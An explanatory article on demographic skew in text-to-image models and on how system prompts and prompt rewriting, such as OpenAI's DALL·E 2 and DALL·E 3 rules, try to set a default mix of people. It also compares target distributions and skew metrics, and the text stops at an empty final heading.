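# System-level instructions and prompt methods for reducing demographic bias in text-to-image generation

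## Why does an image generator need a default for people?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, whose components are public, and OpenAI's DALL·E brought these models to millions of users in 2022. People often ask for a picture of a person without specifying gender, age or ethnicity. The model still produces a particular person, and across many pictures the same few kinds of people tend to recur. Demographic skew is the difference between the mix of people in the pictures and a chosen target mix. Developers can reduce it by retraining the model or altering its inner workings. They can also avoid retraining by writing instructions in ordinary language that change what the image model receives.

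### What the words leave open

The request "a photo of a doctor" specifies only a profession and a medium. To produce the image, a generator must also settle the doctor's age, skin colour, hair and clothes, as well as the room, the light source and the camera height. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argue in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that no description of reasonable length could supply every detail. Many of the gaps are harmless, since few users mind what the carpet looks like. Gender matters more, and it is easy to omit in English because the grammar does not force a speaker to state it. The phrase "a boss addressing workers", for example, leaves the boss's gender open. For such cases, Hutchinson and colleagues expected a model to fall back on the correlations in its training data, and so, quite possibly, to show a man.

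A prompt is underspecified if it asks for a person but leaves an attribute of this kind unstated. The default is whatever the system depicts when neither the prompt nor its context settles the attribute.

An image generator could try to avoid a default by making its pictures as vague as the prompt, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". It might draw a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer. Their alternative, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", returns a set of pictures that covers the range of readings, so "a boss" yields many different people. They think this is more practical because vagueness in language seldom carries over into an image, though someone must still work out which range to cover.

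Neither approach solves the problem. An image of the back of a doctor's head doesn't suit a user who wanted a portrait, and a user who wants a single picture will see only one doctor. Even a system that chose the doctor's gender at random would have a default, because someone would have to set the odds.

### From prompt to picture

The user's text may first pass through a language model that edits or expands it, a step known as prompt rewriting. A text encoder then converts the text into numbers, and those numbers guide the image model, which starts from random noise. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, put the core of this into two equations:

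e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt, f is the text encoder, e is the encoder's numerical output, g is the image model, ε is the noise and x is the picture. The system prompt, s, contains standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before the user's request. Older text encoders don't take a system prompt. Some systems rewrite the user's prompt, replacing u with different text before encoding.

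Much of the research on demographic skew concerns diffusion models. In training, developers add noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by e. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as accurate at step 6 as at step 21, whereas answers about clothing, hair and colour improved considerably between those steps. Details from the prompt were about equally readable at every stage, while details the prompt had left out became easier to read as the image took shape. This fits the idea that a person's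 unspecified features form during generation, although a detail may well exist for some steps before the language model can detect it.

Unstated attributes also seem to form in different layers from stated ones. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with a classifier, and checked which layers of the network best predicted the labels. Self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, predicted them better than the cross-attention layers that bring in the text. Steering a few of those self-attention layers changed the mix of people, so the link is more than a correlation. Earlier work had traced stated attributes to the cross-attention layers. A written rule therefore has to put into e at least a hint of what the image network would otherwise determine by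 itself.

The scope for such a rule depends on the component that processes the prompt. The early Stable Diffusion models used a fixed text encoder called CLIP, and other systems used one called T5. These encoders convert words into numbers and have no slot for standing instructions. Newer systems add a language model. DALL·E 3 uses a separate chatbot, GPT-4, which turns a vague request into a more detailed prompt and sends that to the image model, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In Qwen-Image, SANA 1.5 and FLUX.2, all of which Park and colleagues tested, the language model is part of the text encoder and processes the user's words together with a system prompt.

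Native multimodal models combine the chatbot and the image generator in one model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that takes in and produces text, audio and images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced image generation from inside that network. It contrasts GPT-4o with DALL·E, a diffusion model, and describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. The newsletter Interconnects considered control the most important consequence, because a developer can now align the images using the training that shapes the chatbot's behaviour and character.

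### The early audits

Soon after the models reached the public, researchers began to count who appeared in these pictures. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with "A photo of the face of" followed by an occupation, and made 100 images for each occupation. A pre-trained model classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white. It classified every generated flight attendant as female, although women were only a slight majority in that occupation.

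*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) examined images of 146 professions from two versions of Stable Diffusion and from DALL·E 2. The researchers avoided labelling faces because an invented person has no gender or ethnicity to look up. Instead, they generated reference images from prompts that varied gender and ethnicity, sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and assigned each profession's images to the clusters. About 40% of all the profession images fell into a single cluster, which was typical of prompts for White men.

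DALL·E 2 was the least varied of the three. In the 20% of professions with the highest share of women, about 87% of US workers are women. For those jobs, 83% of the older Stable Diffusion's images fell in clusters linked to the word "woman", compared with 56% of DALL·E 2's. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, likewise found almost no women in DALL·E 2's images of chief executives and computer programmers, while Stable Diffusion's images of nurses and housekeepers showed almost all women.

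The direction of the skew varied between systems. OpenAI reported that, before correction, DALL·E 3 tended to generate people who looked White, female and young. The uncorrected model could also return very similar pictures for one vague prompt. The figures from 2022 and 2023 describe the systems of that time, not the products of 2026.

### Why the same doctor keeps coming back

Each run starts from different noise, but the doctor varies less than the noise does, partly because of the training images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to draw more than 276 million boxes around people in a very large collection of captioned web images and label them. A linear fit based only on how often things occurred together in that collection predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Developers also change the mix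 when they clean their data. OpenAI made its broad filters less strict for DALL·E 3, partly because filters against sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

Captions matter too, in a less obvious way. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, wanted to know whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the skew in its data. For each occupation they computed

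amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. The result is positive if the generated images lie further from an even split. For engineers G was 10 and T was 25, which gives 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points of apparent exaggeration.

But caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the examples with female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, against 30% of those with male mechanics. Among pictures of engineers captioned without a gender word, only 10% showed women, and measured against those pictures, the amplification is zero. A prompt for "an engineer" resembles these captions, which mostly accompany pictures of men. Across occupations, the average amplification was 12.57 points measured against all captions, and 4.35 measured against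 captions that were close to the prompt's wording and had no gender words. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, it dropped to 0.68. The model therefore mostly reproduces the gender balance of the training examples whose captions resemble the prompt.

When a caption contained a gender word, the generated image matched the gender in the training image 98.41% of the time, which suggests that text can steer the output. But the same sensitivity to text makes the default unstable. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, though neither prompt contains a gender word.

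Technical settings can narrow the range further. Many diffusion systems rely on a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step the program makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A larger w makes the image fit the prompt more closely and reduces variety. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on deliberately skewed data and then varied w. Stereotyped combinations were rarer than in the data at low values of w and more common at high values. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the study varied the number of denoising steps instead, and the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the steps increased. Image quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so part of the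 skew came with no improvement in quality. Even at the most favourable setting, about 95% of the lawyers were men, so this kind of tuning reduces the skew but does not change the default.

### Where an instruction can enter

Text can reach the image model from four places.

1. The user's own prompt. Someone who writes "a photo of an elderly woman doctor" has settled age and gender, and the system needs a default only for the rest.
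2. A hidden addition or rewrite. The developer's software, or a language model in front of the image model, alters the prompt after the user sends it. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT in this way for DALL·E 3, to describe people more diversely. Outsiders may not notice: Luccioni and colleagues could not rule out that DALL·E 2 was adding words to their test prompts.
3. The system prompt of a language-model text encoder. The user's words stay as they are, but a different s produces a different e. For a prompt like "A botanist", which Park and colleagues give as an example of underspecification, the standing instructions can affect who the botanist turns out to be.
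4. The instructions of a native multimodal model. One network takes in the developer's instructions and the conversation and also produces the image, so there need not be a separate rewritten prompt for anyone to inspect.

Some researchers doubted early on that text would be enough. "We cannot prompt-engineer our way to a more just, equitable future," wrote Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) in *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, a policy brief. They considered the stereotypes too entrenched and entangled for individual users to deal with alone. A developer's instruction spares users that work because it applies to all of them at once, but it also applies to requests its author never imagined. An instruction to vary the gender of doctors should have no effect when a user asks for a woman, names a real physician, or describes a ward in a time and place where the staff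 were all men. OpenAI warned in 2023 that automatic rewriting may change what a prompt means. Can a written rule change the default without damaging requests that already specify who should appear?

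## How does a written rule change who appears in the picture?

A conditional rule is an instruction that applies only when a condition is met, for example "if the user has not stated the person's gender, choose one". Under this rule, the software should choose a gender for "a doctor" but keep the one given in "a female doctor". The software must complete six steps to do this, and a mistake at any step can change who appears in the picture.

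1. Detect that the user wants a picture of a person.
2. Check which attributes the prompt leaves unstated.
3. Check whether the context settles any of those attributes.
4. Choose values for the attributes that are still open.
5. Write the chosen values into the prompt.
6. Generate the image from the new prompt.

### Two prompts, step by step

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) published the wording of such a rule in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They placed GPT-4 between the user and Stable Diffusion XL and had it answer four questions about each prompt: whether the text mentions a profession or a social media influencer; who in the text does that job; whether the text mentions a country, nationality, race or ethnicity; and whether the person is female, male or of unknown gender. If the race or gender was missing, the system added one at random.

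The question about who does the job helps with prompts such as "a doctor examining an old man". The word "man" describes the patient, but a program that only searched for gender words would wrongly conclude that the user had specified the doctor's gender.

The two doctor prompts would go through the six steps like this, with the random choices as examples:

| Step | "a doctor" | "a female doctor" |
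|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a person? | Yes, the text names a profession | Yes, the text names a profession |
| 2. What is unstated? | Gender and race | Race |
| 3. Does the context settle it? | No | No |
| 4. Choose values | Female, Indian | Black |
| 5. Write them in | "an Indian female doctor" | "a Black female doctor" |
| 6. Generate | An Indian woman, if the image model follows the prompt | A Black woman, if the image model follows the prompt |

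AlDahoul and colleagues used two genders and six racial categories. If every option is equally likely, "a doctor" has 12 possible combinations of gender and race, each with a probability of 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. "A female doctor" has six, each with a probability of 1/6. The rule alters both prompts but keeps the word "female" in the second.

Without any rule, only 4.85% of the 10,000 doctors that Stable Diffusion XL generated were women, according to the study's classifier. AlDahoul and colleagues report that the GPT-4 rule drastically reduced the skew in both race and gender across professions. How far a rule can shift the result depends on how often it fires:

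share of women = q × t + (1 − q) × d

Here q is the share of requests to which the rule adds a gender, t is the share of those additions that are "female", and d is the share of women the image model produces by default. The formula assumes that the image always matches the added word. With d at 4.85% and t at 50%, if the rule adds a gender to every request, 50% of the images show women. If it adds one to only 80% of requests, the figure is about 41%, because the remaining requests still get the default.

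The rule misses some prompts because of its wording. The first question is whether the prompt mentions a profession, so "a photo of a person" would go through unchanged. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest replacing "profession" with "person" for other uses.

A rule must also check each attribute separately. *Ethical-Lens* (2024), which describes a safety layer for open-source image models, includes instructions for a language model to do this. The phrase "female nurse" specifies gender but leaves race and age to be added, while "a male black teacher in middle age" specifies all three. A request for several patients is harder because the rule needs either a description of each patient or a ratio for the group.

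Simple rules are weakest at handling context. The rule used by AlDahoul and colleagues treats any mention of a country as specifying race, so it adds no race to "a doctor in Brazil", and the image model falls back on whatever it associates with Brazilian doctors. Conversely, if a prompt about doctors on a hospital ward in 1850 mentions no country or nationality, the rule would add a random race, however poorly it suited the setting.

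A developer can also decide whether ordinary code or the language model makes the random choice. GPT-4 only has to classify the prompt to answer the four published questions, so a few lines of code could then draw the race and gender. Such code can closely match a target distribution over many requests. If the developer instead tells the language model to pick the values, the proportions depend on how well the model follows an instruction to choose at random.

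### The words that OpenAI added to DALL·E 2

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a "new technique" to make DALL·E's pictures of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), published on 20 July, described the same condition but used "CEO" as the example.

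OpenAI did not explain whether the technique would add a race to a prompt like "a female firefighter," which specifies gender but not race, or whether it applied only when a prompt specified neither.

OpenAI's only evidence was one figure from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not publish the number of users, the prompts or the starting rate. If the figure compares two percentages, the starting rate can't have been above about 8%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The evaluation also measured users' impressions of variety, not the proportions of groups across many images, and it doesn't show how often the technique changed a picture that the user had wanted as it was.

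Neither announcement explained how the technique worked, except that OpenAI applied it "at the system level". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) points out that a user who compared pictures from before and after 18 July could reasonably have guessed that OpenAI had improved its sampling or changed what the model had learned.

The same day, a Twitter user, Andy Baio, concluded that OpenAI was simply adding words for gender and race to some prompts. Baio had given DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Because the prompt is unfinished, any word the software adds at the end becomes the text the sign is supposed to carry.

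Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). For "a person holding a sign that says", DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". When asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign, it drew a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images seldom contained coherent text unless the words were in the prompt. The words were therefore unlikely to be an accident of the image model.

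An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person without a race or gender, the system instructed DALL·E 2 to add them, "with weights based on the world's population". The system therefore had a target distribution, although the blog posts had not given one as a rule for choosing race and gender. The categories and exact weights remained unknown, and OpenAI refused to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

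Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". The first half of that accurately describes the mechanism, since the added words did not change DALL·E 2's learned associations. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster" and said the real problem was the culture behind the training data. But the added words could still change the picture a user got when asking for a firefighter.

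The signs also show a weakness at the fifth step. Software that just adds words to a prompt doesn't account for the sentence around them. OpenAI meant "black" to describe the person, but at the end of an unfinished sentence it became the wording on the sign.

### DALL·E 3 and the rewriting of whole prompts

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI used ChatGPT to rewrite prompts for diversity, taking the whole sentence into account. ChatGPT also removed the names of public figures and replaced brands with generic descriptions.

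OpenAI uses "grounding" to mean adding the details that make a prompt well specified. For example, "a cat dancing to music" is less grounded than "an orange cat dancing to calypso music". For people, grounding can mean stating gender and ethnicity. Under the rule, the system was supposed to transform a prompt only if it was ungrounded. One of OpenAI's examples was "A portrait of a veterinarian", which ChatGPT expanded into several detailed scenes. OpenAI published the resulting pictures from before and after it tuned the instructions to reduce bias.

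The company measured whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and the distribution of the values it added. A rule can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. For example, if ChatGPT added "male" to every request for a doctor, it would specify the missing gender each time without reducing the skew.

OpenAI compared six set-ups. ChatGPT's system prompt was either untuned or tuned to produce more diverse descriptions. After ChatGPT had written its prompt, a second language model either rewrote it again or did not. The second model was GPT-4 or a version of the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned, meaning trained further for the task. The scores were:

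| System prompt | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Tuning the system prompt alone raised the score by 3.2 points. Adding a second rewriting step to the tuned prompt raised it by a further 11.3 points when GPT-4 did the rewriting and 13.1 when the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did, several times the gain from tuning. Even with the untuned system prompt, adding the second step gave a higher score than tuning alone.

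OpenAI nevertheless launched DALL·E 3 with the tuned system prompt and no second rewriting, the set-up that scored 64.0, citing latency, performance and user experience. A second rewriting makes users wait for another language model run before the image model can start, and it gives the company one more component to maintain. A longer or better-worded system prompt adds no stage, because OpenAI had already built ChatGPT's rewriting into the product.

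The reason the extra stage helped so much is less clear. OpenAI says only that further rewriting can improve compliance with its guidelines and produce more varied prompts. One plausible reason is that ChatGPT had to handle the conversation, the safety rules and the composition of the picture at once, while the second model only had to revise a prompt that was already written.

Each score combines accuracy on several sub-tasks that represent what OpenAI considered ideal behaviour, and the company cautions that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. A score of 64.0 therefore does not mean that 64% of the pictures were balanced or that the system handled 64% of users' requests correctly. OpenAI did not publish the sub-tasks, their weights or any margin of error alongside the scores. The large gap between one rewriting and two is fairly convincing because it appears with both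 system prompts and both second models, but the half-point difference between the two second models under the untuned prompt could easily be noise.

OpenAI also published a request that can bypass the rule, which asks for two people who work at "The Bank of the People" and hold signs saying "we the people". The request meets the condition because it leaves their gender and ethnicity open, but OpenAI found that the chat context could keep the diversity instruction from taking effect. Early versions sometimes made the opposite error, adding people to scenes that had none.

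### The rule of December 2023

OpenAI's system card described the conditional transformation but did not print the instructions. The academics Conitzer and Leben quoted some of the wording, obtained from ChatGPT in December 2023, in an article for Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI. The eighth item in a list of guidelines for ChatGPT dealt with people in images. OpenAI has not published its reasons for each clause, but most can be inferred from how the image model uses a prompt.

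ChatGPT had to include "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms". A direct term, such as "Hispanic woman", leaves the image model less to fill in by default. Without the word "each", ChatGPT could specify these details for only one of three requested scientists and leave the other two to the image model. The next instruction, "Adjust only human descriptions", may have been a response to a problem OpenAI had reported in October, when rewriting gave human characteristics to nonhuman characters.

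The next part of the rule covered occupations, with the instruction that "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race". This addresses the doctor problem, but it describes a property of many pictures, and ChatGPT rewrites one request at a time. ChatGPT can vary five scientists within a single prompt, but if five users ask for one scientist each, it has no record of what the other four received. Variety across users then depends on how likely ChatGPT is to choose each gender and race.

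The next clause set those odds by telling ChatGPT to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability", giving as examples "Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian, White". "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean much the same thing, so a literal draw from this list would produce a white person two times in six and each other group one time in six. The list omits East Asian people, although it was only a set of examples. Equal odds were a change from DALL·E 2, for which OpenAI had used weights based on the world's population. Whether they are a fair target is disputed. The clause also supplied no mechanism to produce the odds it stated. It set no odds for gender, and the quoted text does not mention age.

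The December rule also barred ChatGPT from using "various" or "diverse". A prompt for "a group of diverse scientists" is underspecified because it gives no individual a gender or descent, which leaves the group's makeup to the image model. OpenAI's own October examples included a crowd of climate protesters "of various genders and descents", the kind of phrase the rule later prohibited. The ban makes sense for three scientists, but ChatGPT can't describe each person in a crowd of several hundred, and the ban removes the obvious shorthand.

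Other parts of the rule could conflict. ChatGPT's choices had to be "grounded in reality", but it also had to create "exploratory scenes" and sometimes make choices that were "insightful or unique". A male nurse could satisfy all of these requirements, but a choice unusual enough to count as unique may not reflect reality well, and the rule set no order of priority. A final clause required ChatGPT to handle gender and race "in an unbiased way" wherever bias had traditionally been an issue, again with occupations as the example. Since the opening already covered every person, this clause mostly added emphasis for the prompts in which stereotypes are strongest.

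The quoted text has no explicit condition that limits adding a descent to prompts where the user has not stated one. "A female doctor" causes little difficulty, because the prompt already includes a gender and ChatGPT only has to add a descent. "A Nigerian doctor" is harder. Read literally, the rule requires all descents with equal probability, so ChatGPT must infer that the user's word takes precedence. A capable language model will often do so, but the second and third steps then depend on the model's general sense of what users want. Conitzer and Leben marked an omission in the text, so the complete rule may have contained exceptions that they did not quote.

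### What followed the removal

OpenAI had removed the rule from the system prompt by January 2024, only a month after Leben had seen it. Conitzer noticed the removal and asked ChatGPT to "Show a bunch of scientists hanging out", then made the same request for basketball players. The article prints one picture for each request and describes the effects of the removal as obvious, but two pictures are too few to measure the size of the change.

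Conitzer and Leben write that they "cannot be sure" why OpenAI removed the rule. The removal can't have been a reaction to the criticism of Google's Gemini, which came later, in February. They quote instructions from 15 February 2024 about artists' styles, public figures and copyrighted characters, and suggest that OpenAI had become more concerned with legal trouble. That may explain why the company added the new instructions, but not why it dropped the old rule.

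The practice continued elsewhere after the text was removed from ChatGPT. Developers could also use DALL·E 3 through an API, which let their own software send requests to the model. OpenAI had noted in 2023 that the API's safeguards sometimes differed from ChatGPT's. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* describes a similar arrangement for DALL·E 3, in which a language model applied a "safety and quality system message" to the user's prompt. This was intended to produce more diverse and higher-quality images while keeping the user's intent. The API returned the rewritten prompt with the picture, so researchers could see which words the system had added.

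Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected rewritten prompts from OpenAI's API in January 2025, a year after Conitzer had found the rule missing. In one of their randomly selected examples, "a family" became a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black adolescent girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle-Eastern toddler. The rewritten prompt stated each person's descent directly, much as the December 2023 rule had required. This example does not prove that OpenAI was still using the same text, but it shows that the behaviour continued in the API after the rule was removed from ChatGPT.

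The family example also shows the problem with a rule that assigns descent to each person separately. If a program drew a descent for each of five family members from six equally likely options, all five would match in only 1 case out of 1,296, since each of the other four has a one-in-six chance of matching the first. Some families do have members of many descents, for instance through adoption, but using independent draws by default for the word "family" would make families with a single shared descent extremely rare. The third step is supposed to check context, which includes kinship.

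Naming a place in the prompt changed the result. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", DALL·E 3's rewriting produced "An individual of Egyptian descent" running beside the Nile, with pyramids in the background. The rewritten prompt based the person's descent on the country but left gender to the image model. "An opposition politician in Australia" became a politician with "neutral features", with neither descent nor gender stated. These are single examples, but they suggest that the system did not add the same attributes to every underspecified person.

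The rewriting could also add more than the missing attributes. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, requested images of people from 206 countries doing everyday things such as cooking or jogging. The original prompts gave only a country and an activity, but DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the images in which Alsudais saw traditional clothing, and for 16.6% of the others. When a rule relies on context, the model has to infer nationality from "Egypt" without also inferring traditional clothing.

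Microsoft withdrew DALL·E 3 on 4 March 2026, according to the company's *Prompt transformation*, and OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the date for shutting down both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. Prompt rewriting is still in use. With the newer GPT-Image 1.5, Urman and colleagues could choose which language model rewrote the prompts, and in April 2026 they used a small one, GPT-5.4 nano. It turned "a lawyer in Finland" into a description of a Finnish lawyer with a dark suit, a tie and a briefcase in front of snow-dusted buildings, but did not state the lawyer's gender.

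## What mix of people should the default produce, and how is it measured?

A rule that adds demographic details to a prompt like "a doctor" needs target proportions, and so does anyone checking the pictures it produces. OpenAI used world-population weights in 2022 and equal odds in 2023.

### Four possible mixes for 100 doctors

Conitzer and Leben compare the options by imagining 100 generated pictures of doctors. Black people make up about 14% of the US population but 6% of its doctors. The US Census has five official racial groups and treats Hispanic as a separate ethnicity.

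| Target | Black doctors among 100 |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all groups | 20 |
| Share of the population | 14 |
| Share of the profession | 6 |
| No correction | Unclear, perhaps fewer than 6 |

Equal shares are practical because they don't require demographic statistics. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a tool that lets users choose their own target. For prompts such as "a happy person", which have no reliable demographic figures, it falls back on equal shares of six skin types. Equal shares also keep every group visible, and a developer could defend them as compensation for past unfairness. Conitzer and Leben object that equal shares can give a fifth of the pictures to a group that makes up 1% of the population.

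Matching population shares shows a profession as it might look if everyone had the same chance of entering it. The main objection is that the real profession looks different, so viewers who take the images as evidence will get the wrong idea of who works in it. This target can also reduce a minority's share of the images. Nizam and Davis give a sample target for American doctors in which 19.7% are Asian, well above the Asian share of the US population. Matching population shares instead would show fewer Asian doctors as well as more Black ones.

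A developer who matches the profession's actual demographics can check the result against employment statistics, and the pictures suit a news article or brochure about the profession as it is. But this target also reproduces the effects of past barriers to entering the profession. A user who asks for a picture of one doctor would see a Black doctor only six times in 100.

The main argument for no correction, which Conitzer and Leben mention, is that heavily skewed pictures at least make the faults in the training data visible. But an uncorrected model does not simply reproduce real demographics. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women make up 74% of US teachers, but only 17% of the teachers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced. That figure doesn't match the profession, the population or an even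 split, so anyone defending it would need some other justification.

Conitzer and Leben think the best candidates for a target are the demographic shares of the profession and of the population. Developers can reduce the worst skews without choosing a target. If a model shows fewer than six Black doctors in 100, then equal shares, population shares and professional shares would each require showing more, though they differ on how many.

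The targets do conflict in milder cases. Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, examined 1,000 pictures of eye doctors from four generators. Men made up 69% of the doctors pictured, against 73% of US ophthalmologists, so the pictures were closer to an even split than the profession is, but less accurate as a result. Gandhi and colleagues would aim for accuracy in pictures of the profession as it stands, and for something nearer parity in teaching material that shapes who feels welcome in it. That is sensible advice for someone commissioning a picture, but less useful to the developer of a default, who usually doesn't know what the picture is for.

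### Whose population, and in which categories?

A developer who wants the default to match the population must still choose which population. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that DALL·E 3's default might not match the make-up of any specific culture or region, and in 2025 it named fitting pictures more closely to the user's location as an eventual goal. But the user's location is not always the right guide, because a prompt may ask for a scene somewhere else. Baum and Villasenor (2024) point out in *Rendering misrepresentation*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik needs a different mix of people from one in Tokyo.

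Whether AI pictures show too few women doctors depends on the country and career stage of the doctors they are compared with. Women make up 53% of specialty doctors in the NHS England figures that *Seeing Is Believing?* compared with AI pictures, so an even split would slightly under-represent them. *Generative AI in Medicine* compared one set of AI pictures with two groups of American doctors. The pictures showed significantly too few women in 6 of 19 specialties when compared with practising physicians, and in 12 when compared with residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. A developer who wants the pictures to match the current profession has to decide whether to count doctors in training.

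Job titles cause a similar problem, because one title can cover occupations with very different shares of women. Gupta and Brown set the female share of US cleaners at 46%, a weighted average of two official categories: janitors and building cleaners, about 29% female, and maids and housekeepers, about 89%. The four models showed women in 8–20% of pictures of cleaners, below the share in either category. The official category for scientists is 48% female, but it combines physicists (about 20%), biologists (about 50%) and psychologists (about 75%). No model showed women in more than 18% of its pictures of scientists, which is far too few for scientists in general but almost right for physicists.

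An equal-shares target depends on how many groups the developer lists. Each group gets 20 of the 100 doctors if there are five groups, about 17 if there are six, and about 14 if there are seven. The last figure matches the Black share of the US population. A duplicate label also changes the result. ChatGPT's 2023 list includes both "Caucasian" and "White", so following it literally would make about 33 of the 100 doctors white and 17 Black. Merging the two labels would leave five groups with 20 doctors each.

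The labels are also in dispute. Conitzer and Leben note that people of Arab and Middle Eastern descent have complained for years about being classed as White in the US Census, and a company that adopts such labels has to answer that complaint. They also ask whether a target should cover age, disability and religion. Each addition multiplies the number of combinations. Two genders, seven racial groups and three age bands already make 42, which leaves fewer than three doctors for each combination.

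### One group picture or many portraits

Diversity can mean variety among the people in one picture or variety across the pictures that many users receive, and a generator can achieve one without the other.

Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 on both in March and April 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewriting step expanded the request to "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed little of it.

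They then asked 20 times for "a successful person", and all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared white, male and young. The rewritten prompts described tailored suits and city views but gave no ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model filled these in. The skew is plainly large, and a test that used only group pictures would have missed most of it. However, 20 pictures cannot show that the model never produces anyone else. If 10% of its pictures of a successful person showed women, a run of 20 men would occur about 12% of the time.

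### Putting a number on the skew

The simplest measure is the class share, the percentage of pictures in each category. Researchers often pool it over many prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. For example, if a generator draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman, the pooled share would be 50/50 in a test with equal numbers of each.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of pictures is spread over the categories. On a scale from 0 to 1 it is

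entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where K is the number of categories and p₁ to p_K are their shares. A category with no pictures adds zero. The result is 0 if all the pictures fall into one category and 1 if they are evenly spread. For the imaginary doctors and nurses, the pooled entropy is 1, but the entropy is 0 for each prompt separately.

The frequency of mixed outputs is the share of prompts that produce more than one category at least once in a fixed number of tries. OpenAI uses 20 tries. If a prompt produces men with probability p, its chance of counting as mixed for gender is

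1 − p²⁰ − (1 − p)²⁰

This test is lenient because one woman in 20 pictures is enough to pass. A prompt that produces 95% men has a 64% chance of passing.

Another measure is the distance between the shares in the pictures and a chosen reference. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019) introduced the version that researchers now call Fair Discrepancy or fairness discrepancy:

distance = √[(p₁ − r₁)² + (p₂ − r₂)² + … + (p_K − r_K)²]

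The reference shares, r₁ to r_K, can represent any target, including a profession's real make-up, but many studies use a uniform reference, in which every group has the same share. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025), for instance, defines the reference as uniform.

Entropy has a uniform target built in as well. Women make up 87% of registered nurses in the United States. A generator that reproduced this share exactly would have an entropy of only 0.56, so a developer aiming for accuracy would appear to be doing badly. Entropy also doesn't show which group dominates, since a set of images with 79% men has the same value as one with 79% women.

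### What OpenAI reported in 2025

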